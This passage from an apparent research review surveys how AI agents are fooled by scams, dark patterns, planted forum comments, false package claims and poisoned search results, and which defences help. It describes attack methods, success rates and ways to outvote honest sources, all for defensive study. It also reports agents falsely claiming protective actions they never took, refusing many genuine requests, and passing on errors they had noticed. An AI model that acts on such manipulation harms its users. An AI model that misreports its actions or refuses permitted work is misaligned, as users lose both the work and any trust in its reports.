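The evidence for commitment is more consistent than the evidence for authority, but the effect may have a different cause in agents than in people. Psychologists explain the human effect by people's wish to act consistently with their past behaviour. An agent has a simpler reason to take a step that seems to be part of its task, because it was asked to complete that task. Boots similarly warns against assuming that agents share human psychology because they respond to the same cues.

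### Scams that build up over a conversation

Many scammers win a person's trust over several messages before asking for much. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to government figures cited in *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026). *SEA* tested agents on 320 such scams in Chinese and English, based on real fraud cases. A language model played the scammer and could reach the agent only by sending messages. The agent controlled simulated apps for payments, shopping and other daily tasks, and a scam succeeded only if the agent moved money or gave away sensitive information.

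Scams in Chinese succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, with nine other models in between. Success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4% in English, but the researchers didn't test GPT-6 there. GPT-6 lost an average of 67 yuan per task in Chinese, and Qwen3-8B lost 3,536. The largest loss in a single conversation was over 40,000 yuan.

The scammer often began with a small request, such as a 50-yuan registration fee, and worked up to 3,000 yuan or more. This resembles the commitment principle, but He and colleagues suggest instead that agents judged each request separately and didn't consider the growing total. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Scams written by language models, which tended to ask for large sums without building up to them, succeeded against Qwen3-8B at most 31.3% of the time. However, those scams had other flaws, such as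 referring to nonexistent information about the user.

Agents rarely checked what the scammer told them. In the Chinese tests, the models verified an average of 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and the best model verified 31.6%. Scams succeeded much more often when checking was impossible. In the hardest tests, accomplices confirmed the story when the agent made enquiries, which sometimes made the agent more confident. As with synthetic consensus, consulting a second source helped only if it was independent of the first.

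Agents sometimes resisted scams without recognising them. GPT-5.4 lost money or information in only 18.1% of the Chinese tests, but it also refused 45% of genuine requests in a separate test. Some agents claimed to have taken protective steps, such as calling the police, when they had done nothing.

The effect of blatant manipulation varied by model. When the scammer also ordered the agent to ignore its safety rules, the scam's success rate fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6 but rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4.

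### When people take the same test

None of these attacks has a human success rate to compare with, and rates from separate studies are a poor substitute. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) notes that people fall for about 9% to 20% of simulated phishing, while email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. But the figure for agents comes from instructions chosen to make them fail. Human rates also depend on the email. *LLM agents security duality* cites research in which people clicked on nearly 47% of phishing emails written by AI agents. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) doesn't compare its agents with people in earlier studies because the websites and tasks were different.

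*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compares how people and agents respond to dark patterns when given the same tasks. Dark patterns are website designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as paying for an extra that the site has already selected. The 200 human participants didn't know that the sites were manipulative. The table shows how often each design worked on people and on six agents.

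| Design | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake popularity or testimonials | 17.7% | 60–94% |
| False urgency | 22.7% | 50–88% |
| Misleading wording or layout | 23.3% | 47–66% |
| Unwanted action presented as required | 33.8% | 46–72% |
| Obstacles to the user's choice | 44.0% | 86–100% |
| Hidden or preselected extras | 54.5% | 50–86% |
| All designs | 31.0% | 60–79% |

Agents did worse than people overall, and they had different weaknesses. Fake popularity was the least effective design on people but one of the most effective on agents. If models simply copied human susceptibility from their training text, the same designs should have been most effective on both groups.

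Guo and colleagues found a much closer match between people and agents. They added dark patterns to real shopping and travel sites and tested 29 people and five agents. People avoided the patterns 67.5% of the time, and the agents avoided them 62% to 68% of the time. Both groups often missed preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information, but avoided fake social proof more than 85% of the time.

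Test design may explain part of the disagreement. Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's results to make the designs on their artificial sites harder to resist, which could have tuned them to agents' weaknesses. But agents also did worse than people on copies of 100 real sites, where the designs worked 55% to 71% of the time on agents and 33% on people. Social proof may also have meant different things in the two studies. In Guo and colleagues' example, it promotes a free trial the user didn't ask for, which an agent can decline without affecting its task. Social proof is harder to ignore when the task is to choose a good product and popularity seems relevant. The participants in the second study were young and well educated, and all shopped online at least weekly.

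Earlier results are also mixed. Shah and Ozgur found that people handled a false search result far better than GPT-5 did, but everyone in Kao and colleagues' user study missed the malicious instructions.

Together, these studies tested people and agents with the same fake popularity and false urgency cues, though the results for popularity conflict. None of them gave people and agents the same appeal to authority, commitment, reciprocity, liking or unity, so the comparison for those principles relies on separate experiments with similar-looking results.

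### How agents differ from human victims

Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. Wu and colleagues warn that agents "automate trust at scale", because one deceptive page can mislead thousands of them. A scammer who targets people has to deal with differences in knowledge and temperament, but an attacker who finds a message that works on a popular model can reuse it on every copy. The copies won't all respond the same way each time, but the attacker needs only some of them to fall for it.

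A message that works on one model may not work on others. In TRAP, attacks that fooled GPT-5 also fooled the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. Tan and colleagues found larger differences between agents. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email the researchers tailored to any of the six agents, while other agents missed many.

Agents may also fail to learn from being deceived. A person who loses money to a scam may be suspicious of similar messages for years. Unless its harness saves notes or the developer retrains the model, an agent usually starts a new session with no record of the last one and could fall for the same trick again. None of these experiments tested whether a record of past scams makes agents more careful.

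Urgent wording can also influence an agent, even without the physical stress that can cloud a person's judgement. In one test by Cuvin and colleagues, a pop-up claimed that an air fryer would soon be gone. When allowed only a little reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose another product. When allowed much more, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as evidence that the air fryer might be worth buying, and chose it.

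More reasoning also raised the overall success rate of dark patterns on Gemini from 37.6% to 71.2%. But with little reasoning, the model often failed to complete the task or trigger the dark pattern, so some of its apparent resistance was probably incompetence.

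## Does telling an agent to be sceptical work?

Warnings and instructions to check sources usually make agents somewhat harder to fool, but many attacks still succeed, and some agents start to reject good advice. The wording matters a great deal. Agents respond better to instructions to compare or do something specific than to a general request to be unbiased.

### Telling a model to ignore the source

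For the news experiment in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any particular outlet. The instruction did little to change which articles the models chose, and in some cases they chose left-leaning and centrist articles even more often.

Telling models what to prioritise worked much better when they had to choose between Amazon sellers of the same product. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When they told it to prioritise delivery time, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%, but price had less influence on its choices.

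The researchers argue that these results are compatible because the news instruction told models to suppress a preference of their own, while the shopping instruction told them to consider a particular factor, price. Models can also compare prices as numbers, whereas an instruction to ignore the outlet gives them no criterion for comparing articles. A model that associates an outlet with good journalism may not treat that association as a bias. Most of the Amazon sellers were little known, so the models probably had weaker preferences to overcome.

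Song and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave five models pairs of equally suitable products without prices, one from a favoured shop and one from a disfavoured shop. The models chose the favoured shop's product 69% to 96% of the time. Telling them that a product's web address had nothing to do with its price changed that share by at most 1.3 percentage points, while telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points.

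Only GPT-5.4-nano came close to an even split, at 52%. The other four models still chose the favoured shop's product at least 74% of the time. This remedy also replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer has to know in advance which shops a model disfavours.

Naming a factor helps less when the page gives a persuasive reason to disregard it. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked agents to choose between two software packages. The description of the attacker's package contained a false claim about the honest one, for example that its developers had abandoned it, while the registry's own data favoured the honest package. When the researchers asked for an actively maintained package, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's in all 72 tests.

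They then told the model to decide by the latest release date and by whether the registry marked a package as deprecated, meaning no longer recommended. It still chose the attacker's package in 45 of the 72 tests, but never did so when they removed the false claim. In one case, it correctly reported that the honest package had the more recent release, then installed the attacker's package because it was described as the successor.

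### Labelling text as unverified

Developers could also leave the choice of factor to the agent and warn it that the text may be unreliable. Louck and colleagues tried this in two steps. They first rewrote each description as a statement by its publisher, but the attack still worked in all 72 tests. The model often repeated that the publisher had made the claim and then reasoned as if the claim were true.

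Next, they added a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions or their statements about other packages. This reduced the attack's success to 51 of 72 tests, or 71%. In at least some of the failed attacks, the model compared the publisher's claim with the release dates and trusted the dates. A warning may therefore work best when the agent has better evidence to check the claim against, which it may not have when reading an obscure forum answer.

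The warning also changed the model's choice in 9.3% of 353 package pairs with no planted claim. Rewriting the descriptions had already changed 6.2% of these choices, so the new format may account for much of this effect. The changed choices weren't necessarily worse.

These tests of warnings used only one model, and others respond very differently to the same attack. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 never tried to install the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 tried to in 60% of tests. A warning can't help a model that already resists the attack, and nobody has shown how much it would help Opus 5.

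Labelling only the suspicious sentence worked much better. The label contained the publisher's name, a note that nobody had verified the claim, and an instruction not to base the choice on it. The attack succeeded in only three of 72 tests, but a separate program had to find the sentence first. In those three tests, the agent mistook the label for an official warning about the honest package, so the label itself acted as an authority cue.

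A general warning did better in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three agents discussed questions about common sense, facts and morality, and some or all of them had read a false passage. The researchers added one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The gain was up to 18 percentage points when the agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker's answer decided the outcome.

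When the passage was true or absent, the warning changed accuracy under voting by between −6 and +3 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but each test had fewer than 200 questions, so it could have missed a small loss.

The agents could answer many of the questions without the passage, so an agent that wrongly distrusted a true passage could use its own knowledge. This may also be why scepticism did little harm. A coding agent stuck on an unfamiliar error doesn't have that knowledge to fall back on. Claude Opus 5 didn't either in Bronder's tests, where marking records as unchecked made it less accurate but not noticeably safer.

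### Telling agents to check

Chen and colleagues went further and told agents to examine sources, compare them with one another and look for signs of prompt injection. They based these instructions on advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. They tested the instructions on three models and separately ran the same models in OpenClaw with its default settings. The table shows the attack success rate across all six attacks.

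| Model | No defence | Defensive instructions | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The instructions prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on MiniMax-M2.7, but only about a fifth of those on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. The instructions combined several kinds of advice, so the results don't show which part helped. OpenClaw made two models safer and Gemini 3 Flash slightly less safe.

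Chen and colleagues don't report whether the defensive instructions also made agents reject good products. They measured wrongful rejection only in the separate test of add-on skills, where Claude Sonnet 4.6, given no defensive instructions, dismissed the genuine OpenClaw in most clean cases.

Bi and colleagues tested cautious instructions on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol. They gave each of ten agents the same shopping questions with both ordinary and cautious instructions. The cautious instructions made agents look for independent evidence more often. But agents that had already accepted the brand as a candidate rarely dropped it after checking.

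This may be because an agent can find little about a fake brand and has to treat that lack of evidence as a reason for doubt, which the agents in Salesforce's experiment often failed to do. Still, Bi and colleagues measured recovery only among agents that had accepted the brand at some point, so their measure leaves out any benefit of keeping agents from considering the brand at all.

Instructions to verify seem to work better when the agent has a way to recognise the truth. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, put plausible errors into the results of web searches, calculations and document summaries. In the main experiment, 14 models repeated the errors from web searches 68% of the time on average. Instructions to verify made agents repeat errors from all three tools less often, and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

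The search questions had real answers, and the models got 55% of them right without searching. This gave them some basis for doubting a false result, which they wouldn't have for an invented product.

Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to the search results. A "low" label made every model they tested less likely to repeat the error, though the instructions to verify gave the best overall balance. For ordinary web pages, someone would first have to work out which results to label "low".

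Newer models still have this problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated plausible errors from altered search results about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they did so 33% to 40% of the time.

Some agents questioned a result in their written reasoning and even mentioned the right answer, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Telling agents to report such conflicts might therefore help users even when the agents can't resolve them.

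Asking a model to review its finished answer looks less promising. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1, and had GPT-5.4-mini rate the same answers. When an attack had succeeded, the models gave their answers an average of 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini gave them 0.30. When it had failed, the averages were 0.80 and 0.75. The models were therefore most overconfident when an attack had succeeded and the answer needed correcting.

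A separate reviewer can also come too late to help. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims after the other agents had answered but before they voted. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but didn't improve accuracy for any model or task.

### Asking for a credibility rating first

Asking an agent about credibility can change what it does, even without a warning. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the credibility rating before each request in their experiment with false notices, harmful actions increased by 15 percentage points on average. The increase was 27 points for notices about payments or login details and 7 points for logistics notices.

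The table shows how often models acted on false notices with the question, without it, and when the researchers added a short warning about misinformation. The last two columns show how often models correctly carried out requests based on genuine notices.

| Model | False notices, no rating | False, rating first | False, rating and warning | Genuine, rating first | Genuine, rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
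| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Asking for a rating first made four of the five models safer, but Qwen3-14B acted on nearly every notice with or without the question. Tests that include this question may therefore overstate a model's safety.

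A developer could build the question into an agent's routine. In a separate test with real scams and false claims, the question reduced harmful actions from 92% to 78% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 87% in Gemma-2-9B. Both models carried out 97.5% of genuine requests with or without it. But these are small, old models, and they still took most of the harmful actions.

The warning reduced harmful actions further in the same four models, by 8 to 21 points compared with unrelated text of similar length. Longer messages that added examples of misinformation and explained what was wrong with them did no better. Reminding models of their own ratings worked about as well as the warning on average, and much better in Gemma-2-9B, where it reduced harmful actions from 83% to 56%. The models had rated the notices in all of these tests, so the results don't show how well the warning would work without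 the rating question.

### Scoring trust and distrust together

With the warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on far fewer false notices, but it also failed to carry out nearly half of the genuine requests it had previously completed. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are and how much harm they do.

As in the earlier rule for acting on a notice, *p* is the chance that it is genuine, *b* the gain from acting on a genuine one and *c* the cost of acting on a false one. If a warning reduces actions on genuine notices by *G* and actions on false ones by *H*, it helps on average when (1 − *p*)*Hc* is greater than *pGb*, or

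*c* / *b* > [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*G* / *H*)

For Gemini, *G* is 0.41 and *H* is 0.22. If half of all notices are false, the warning is worthwhile when the harm from a harmful action is at least 1.9 times the benefit of a genuine one. If only one notice in 100 is false, the harm has to be about 185 times the benefit. For Gemma-2-27B, which lost fewer genuine actions, the figure is about 35.

The same rates can help to show whether a warning improved a model's judgement or just made it more cautious. Signal detection theory treats a model as if it gave each notice a trust score and acted on every notice above a threshold. A higher threshold prevents harmful actions but also blocks genuine ones. Better judgement means a wider gap between the scores of genuine and false notices. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the gap in standard deviations is

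*d*′ = *z*(genuine) − *z*(false)

Here *z* converts the share of notices a model acted on into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Before the warning, Gemini acted on 89% of genuine notices and 29% of false ones, which gives 1.23 − (−0.55) = 1.78. With the warning, it acted on 48% and 7%, which gives −0.05 − (−1.48) = 1.43. The gap didn't widen, so the warning seems to have made Gemini more cautious but no better at choosing which notices to act on. The small decrease in the gap could be chance. The same calculation shows no improvement in the other three models whose harmful actions fell.

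With the warning, all five models became better at rating genuine notices as more credible than false ones, but their actions didn't improve in the same way. A test that measured only credibility ratings would have made the warning look like a better defence than it was.

In another of Kanaan and colleagues' experiments, an unrelated message made Llama-3.1-8B more sceptical of both genuine and misleading reports but barely changed its ability to tell them apart. A test of a warning should therefore compare it with an unrelated message of the same length. Otherwise, an effect that any extra text would have had may be attributed to the warning.

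The harm from making agents more sceptical is still hard to compare across studies because they measured it differently. Louck and colleagues counted changed choices, and Kanaan and colleagues counted completed requests. Becker and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, measured accuracy when the information was correct. Some studies, including Kumar and Chopra's test of removing an authority direction, didn't measure whether agents rejected true advice.

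A fair test would give an agent pairs of cases that look equally credible, one with true advice and one with planted advice, and measure how often the agent follows each, with and without the instruction to be sceptical. Kanaan and colleagues come close by pairing each false notice with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. The test should also include questions that the agent can't answer from its own knowledge, because wrongly rejecting a true source probably does the most harm on those questions.

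For agents that can search, the test should also record what happens between reading a claim and answering. Bi and colleagues report three rates that help locate a failure: how often an agent that saw the false claim endorsed it, how often it found new independent evidence, and how often it dropped the brand after accepting it and then checking. A separate judge, which doesn't know which pages the attacker planted, scores how useful each answer is, so an agent that avoids the fake brand by giving no useful recommendation would score low.

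Researchers could test a coding agent with pairs of imitation Stack Overflow answers that have the same votes and accepted-answer tick. One answer would recommend a suitable package and the other a harmless stand-in for a malicious one. The researchers would record how often the agent installed each package, how often it checked the package first, and whether it still fixed the error. They should count installations followed by a warning separately from those without one.

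## Can training or outside checks make agents more careful?

Training has made small models much better at refusing false requests, and programs that check an agent's actions have blocked most attacks in tests. But researchers have mostly tested each defence on the kind of attack they designed it for, and several defences work only if someone already knows which sources are reliable. Package installs are easier to protect in one respect, because a program can look up some facts about a package without judging how convincing the advice to install it is.

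### Teaching models to use credibility labels

One early idea was to label each document by credibility and train the model to use the label. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, called this credibility-aware generation. They took existing questions with accompanying documents, used a search program to score how well each document matched its question, and turned the scores into high, medium and low labels. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the right answer, and asked it to explain the answer using the labels. They then trained three small models to write similar explanations.

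The training was necessary because ordinary models made limited use of the labels. In one test, models answered four-option questions about the news. Three quarters of the articles they read were fake, and every fake had a low label. A standard version of Mistral 7B answered 20% of the questions correctly without labels and 32% with them. The version that Pan and colleagues had trained did much better, answering 61% correctly, but it still made many mistakes despite having these labels.

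In training, the labels reflected only how relevant a text was to the question. But the trained models also followed labels based on a source's reliability, so they had learned to use whatever labels they received rather than judge sources themselves. Their accuracy therefore depends heavily on the quality of the labels. When Pan and colleagues replaced the search program's labels with perfect ones on three sets of questions, their smaller Llama model's accuracy rose by an average of 14 percentage points. The same training would presumably help an attacker who obtained a high label for a false page.

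*CrEst* (2025) proposes a way to supply the missing labels automatically. It rates retrieved documents as more credible when they are close in meaning to the others. One version works with closed models, and another changes the internal activations of open ones. The method should catch a single false page among many honest ones, but it could reward synthetic consensus, because pages by one author agree closely. It could also favour common mistakes, such as the insecure Java code that appeared in 32 near-identical Stack Overflow answers.

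### Training on false notices

Developers can also train a model directly on the decision to act or refuse. Kanaan and colleagues did this with two of the small models from their experiments on false notices. They used 249 invented false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct actions. For comparison, they trained other copies on genuine notices only. They tested all the models on 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests, with and without first asking for a credibility rating. The table shows how often the models complied with each kind of message.

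| Model | Attacks, untrained | Attacks, trained on genuine only | Attacks, trained on both | Genuine, untrained | Genuine, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

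Training on both genuine and fake notices prevented many harmful actions. When the models were trained on genuine notices alone, they acted on almost every attack, probably because every training example rewarded them for acting. Developers who train agents mainly on successfully completed tasks could have the same problem, though this experiment didn't test that.

Unlike the short warning in the same study, the training seems to have improved the models' judgement. The measure *d*′, calculated from the rates in the table, is the gap between a model's trust in genuine and false messages. With the rating question, training on both kinds of notice raised *d*′ from about 1.2 to 2.4 in Llama and from about 0.8 to 2.0 in Gemma. These figures are rough because small changes in rates near 100% greatly affect *d*′.

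Asking the trained Gemma for a rating prevented more attacks, but it also stopped many genuine actions. The gap was no wider when the model was asked for a rating (2.0) than when it wasn't (2.5), so asking seems to have made the model more cautious without making it better at telling attacks from genuine actions.

The protection may not be reliable. Llama's results without the rating question varied so much across three training runs that the benefit could have been due to chance. Kanaan and colleagues also used the same simulated tools in training and testing, and they didn't check whether the models got worse at other tasks.

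### Why ranking instructions leaves false claims alone

Another kind of training, called instruction-hierarchy training, teaches a model whose instructions to follow. The developer's rules usually outrank the user's requests, and text from web pages and tools ranks last. If a web page contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the model should ignore it because text from a web page has no authority over the agent.

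But a false claim need not contain an instruction. If a page falsely describes one package as the maintained successor to another, the claim doesn't conflict with anything the developer or user has asked for, so the ranking doesn't apply. An attacker can still mislead a model that has learned to treat web pages as information rather than commands, because the model has to decide how much of that information to believe.

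Schlichtkrull makes a similar argument about models trained to recognise hidden instructions. Hidden instructions almost never worked in the product tests by Chen and colleagues, so better training against such instructions would not stop most of the successful attacks in that study.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

A model that can't judge a claim from its wording may be able to judge the source by its record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system that answers the question separately from each source's documents, discards answers that the documents don't support, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then weights each answer by its source's reliability and chooses the one with the highest total. To save time, the system can use only a few of the most reliable sources with relevant documents.

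The right weights are easiest to work out for a question with two equally likely answers. If a source is right with probability *p*, its answer multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by *p* / (1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weight is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A source that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, while one that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. Two of these weaker sources have a combined weight of 0.81, so the reliable source should win even if both disagree with it. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the reliable source is right. Six of the weaker sources would have to agree to outvote it.

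Hwang and colleagues use a simpler weight that also works for questions with more than two answers. They multiply a source's reliability by the number of sources and subtract 1. With three sources, the reliable one has a weight of 1.7 and the two weaker ones have 0.8 each, so the reliable source still narrowly outweighs the other two combined, 1.7 to 1.6.

Both rules assume that the sources make mistakes independently. If one of the weaker sources copied the other, as people often do on Stack Overflow, the two should count as one source.

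The rules also require an accurate record of each source's reliability, which Hwang and colleagues estimate from agreement between sources, without known correct answers. They start by giving every source equal weight and asking a set of test questions. The system scores each source by the share of its answers that match the answers that win the weighted vote, then adjusts the weights and repeats until they settle. This method consistently beat ordinary retrieval in tests with simulated sources, some mostly honest and others mostly dishonest.

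A coordinated majority could turn that process against honest sources. Suppose one author runs three of five sites and gives the same false answer on all of them, while the two honest sites agree on the truth. The three sites win every vote in the first round, so their estimated reliability is 100% and that of the honest sites is 0%. The new weights are 4 for each dishonest site and −1 for each honest one, so the false answer wins the next round by a wider margin.

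An attacker can also be honest about everything except one product. No record of past answers would reveal that, whether the system estimates reliability from votes or people check every answer by hand. A newcomer's record also depends on what counts as a source. If Stack Overflow counts as one source, a newcomer gets the site's good record, but if each author counts separately, most newcomers have no record.

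A cruder method gives every source of the same type a fixed weight. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight they chose for its source type, such as 0.90 for a government page and 0.40 for user-generated content. A forum post with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.36, while a government page with a similarity of 0.45 would score 0.405 and rank higher.

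The test used ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which contained planted misinformation. Without the weights, planted documents took 16 of the 50 places in the top five results. With the weights, they still took 14, and for two questions they took more places than before. The planted documents were accurately labeled as user-generated or AI-generated, but an attacker who passed off a post as a government page would get the higher weight.

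### Comparing each action with the user's task

Other defences leave the model unchanged and check its actions before they are carried out. Wu and colleagues built a module called SUPERVISOR to stop their AgentBait attacks, in which a web page persuades an agent to take a harmful step. The module sits between the model and the browser and uses a second language model to make two comparisons.

SUPERVISOR first compares the page with facts the agent already has. For example, if the user's instructions give an employer's email address, the module can catch a form that sends the application to a slightly different address.

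The module also compares the proposed action with limits based on the user's request. It sorts actions into ordinary browsing, risky clicks such as downloads, and entering or submitting content. It sorts information into general text, personal details and sensitive data such as bank card numbers. If the user asked the agent to read reviews, the agent shouldn't need to enter a home address, so the module would block that step.

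SUPERVISOR reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 78.1% relative to agents without a defence, but agents took 7.7% longer. On 500 ordinary web tasks, the average completion rate fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. A rival module, AGrail, reduced the attacks' success rate by 63.9%, but its agents completed only 72.4% of the ordinary tasks. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt barely affected the completion rate but was the weakest defence.

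Attacks still succeeded about 17% of the time in a sample of 100 tasks, and the rate hardly changed when Wu and colleagues ran SUPERVISOR on seven different language models. In the failures they examined, the module sometimes missed a contradiction on a page with a lot of text. It also failed on vague requests, such as when a user asked the agent only to "complete the form" and the module couldn't determine which private details the form should contain.

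Three of the five types of task in the tests favoured SUPERVISOR by supplying a fact that contradicted the attacker's message. In one success, SUPERVISOR blocked a request for an identity number because the instructions said the application didn't require sensitive information. Real users rarely give instructions that rule out a scam in advance.

The module would probably not have stopped the bad install in the Stack Overflow example. Installing a package is a normal part of getting a project running, and the user said nothing that contradicts the answer, so the install would pass both comparisons. SUPERVISOR can call outside services that check whether a link is safe, but Wu and colleagues turned this feature off because their test pages weren't on the public web.

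### Looking for evidence against the claim

To catch false advice that fits the task, an agent needs evidence from other sources. Schlichtkrull argues that researchers already study this problem as automated fact-checking and should adapt their methods to protect agents. An agent would choose which claims to check, search for evidence, assess the sources, decide what to believe and explain the decision to the user. Each check takes time and money, so a claim about a payment deserves more effort than one about a café's opening hours.

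Schlichtkrull tested how much fact-checks and critical descriptions of sources could help, using 60 invented scenarios in finance, healthcare, law, politics, charity and the sale of useless products. In each scenario, an agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models included it about 88% of the time on average. A one-sentence fact-check refuting the document lowered that rate to 39%, a critical description of the source lowered it to 15%, and the two together lowered it to about 5%.

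All 19 models responded more to the criticism of the source than to the refutation of the claim. This fits the evidence that models give weight to who is speaking, and it suggests that developers can also use that tendency to protect agents. But an attacker could write false criticism of an honest source. Louck and colleagues did something similar when they made agents reject a good package by claiming its developers had abandoned it.

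The experiment shows how models respond to correct fact-checks that Schlichtkrull wrote in advance. It doesn't test whether they can find such evidence themselves. It also included no honest documents, so it can't show how often warnings would make an agent reject good information.

Real fact-checking systems are much less reliable. Schlichtkrull reports that the best ones correctly assess 60% to 65% of real-world claims. Suppose a system gets 65% of both true and false claims right, and one claim in ten is false. Out of 100 claims, it would reject 6.5 false ones and 31.5 true ones. An agent that followed every rejection would discard far more good advice than bad. Real systems may have different error rates for true and false claims, but a check that is right about two thirds of the time can't safely overrule every source.

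A database of existing fact-checks can help with old scams because misleading claims often reappear. It is less useful for an invented product or a package uploaded yesterday. Attackers can also plant false evidence where the checker will search, for example by creating several pages that agree. Charity appeals are hard to check because people may want to donate after a disaster before reliable evidence exists. Almost every attack involving charity appeals succeeded when the models had no fact-check or warning.

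### Blocking forums and filtering text

The simplest way to keep planted comments away from an agent is to block every site where ordinary users can post. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, one of the research systems from their Reddit experiment, by blocking eight user-generated sites and rerunning all 176 questions. The system used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 because it didn't search for replacements. An automated judge scored the reports 4.26 out of 5 on average, down from 4.30.

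The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, although the measured loss is tiny. They argue that the judge mostly rewarded good writing and may not have noticed that first-hand experience was missing. This conclusion and the small measured loss could both be right if blocking hardly affects the average report but removes the only useful source for some questions. A developer with an obscure error probably has such a question, since the fix may exist only in a forum thread. Blocking also doesn't protect against false pages on the attacker's own website.

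Zhang and colleagues found no lightweight filter that could remove planted comments and keep honest ones. They first tried measures of how predictable a text is to a language model. Such measures can catch some older attacks, which used strings of odd words. But the planted comments were fluent and tended to be more predictable than real forum posts, so a filter that removed unpredictable text would have discarded genuine comments and kept the advertising.

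The researchers also compared the altered reports with clean reports on the same questions. The attack usually changed only a small part of the text, so each altered report was more similar to its clean version than clean reports on related questions were to one another. A user or program looking for unusual reports would have little to notice.

Asking another language model to inspect every retrieved text might catch more, but the researchers estimated only how many model calls this would add. Checking user-generated pages would add 7% to 11%, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. A strict filter would also reject honest recommendations from people who like a product, since a planted comment can be identical.

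### Checking a package before it runs

Some package checks don't depend on whether the advice is persuasive. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that intercepts Claude Code's install commands. It checks whether the package exists, how old it is, whether its name is suspiciously close to another package's, which server it comes from and whether the version has known security flaws. It also looks for servers that an attacker has hidden in project files or settings. If any check fails, the program blocks the command before the package can run.

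The program caught the problem in 10 of the 11 scenarios the researchers tested. In a separate test on the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages, its name and source checks wrongly flagged five, each with a name one character different from another package's.

Suppose that one recommended package in 1,000 is malicious, and that a program that checks packages catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 installs, it would catch nine malicious packages and raise about 50 false alarms. Only about 15% of the alarms would be real, but a developer would see an alarm just once in every 170 installs or so. That seems acceptable if each alarm takes a few minutes to investigate.

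However, the program's results come from tests on the attacks that Bagmar and Saraf designed it to stop. The false-alarm test covered only popular packages and left out the age check. Legitimate packages are also new at first, so an age check could raise many more false alarms on the obscure packages that forum answers sometimes recommend.

The program missed only one scenario, in which an error message recommended a package that the project didn't need. It was a real package from the official registry, and its name, server and version all looked normal, so the program didn't block it. A planted forum answer can also name a real package, so the program could miss that too.

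A registry or signing service can confirm which account or project published a package. This would expose a package that falsely uses a company's name, such as the one in the cryptocurrency attack. It wouldn't show that the publisher is honest, because an attacker can sign a malicious package under their own account. Signing tools already exist, but Bagmar and Saraf report that no coding agent uses them before installing a Python package.

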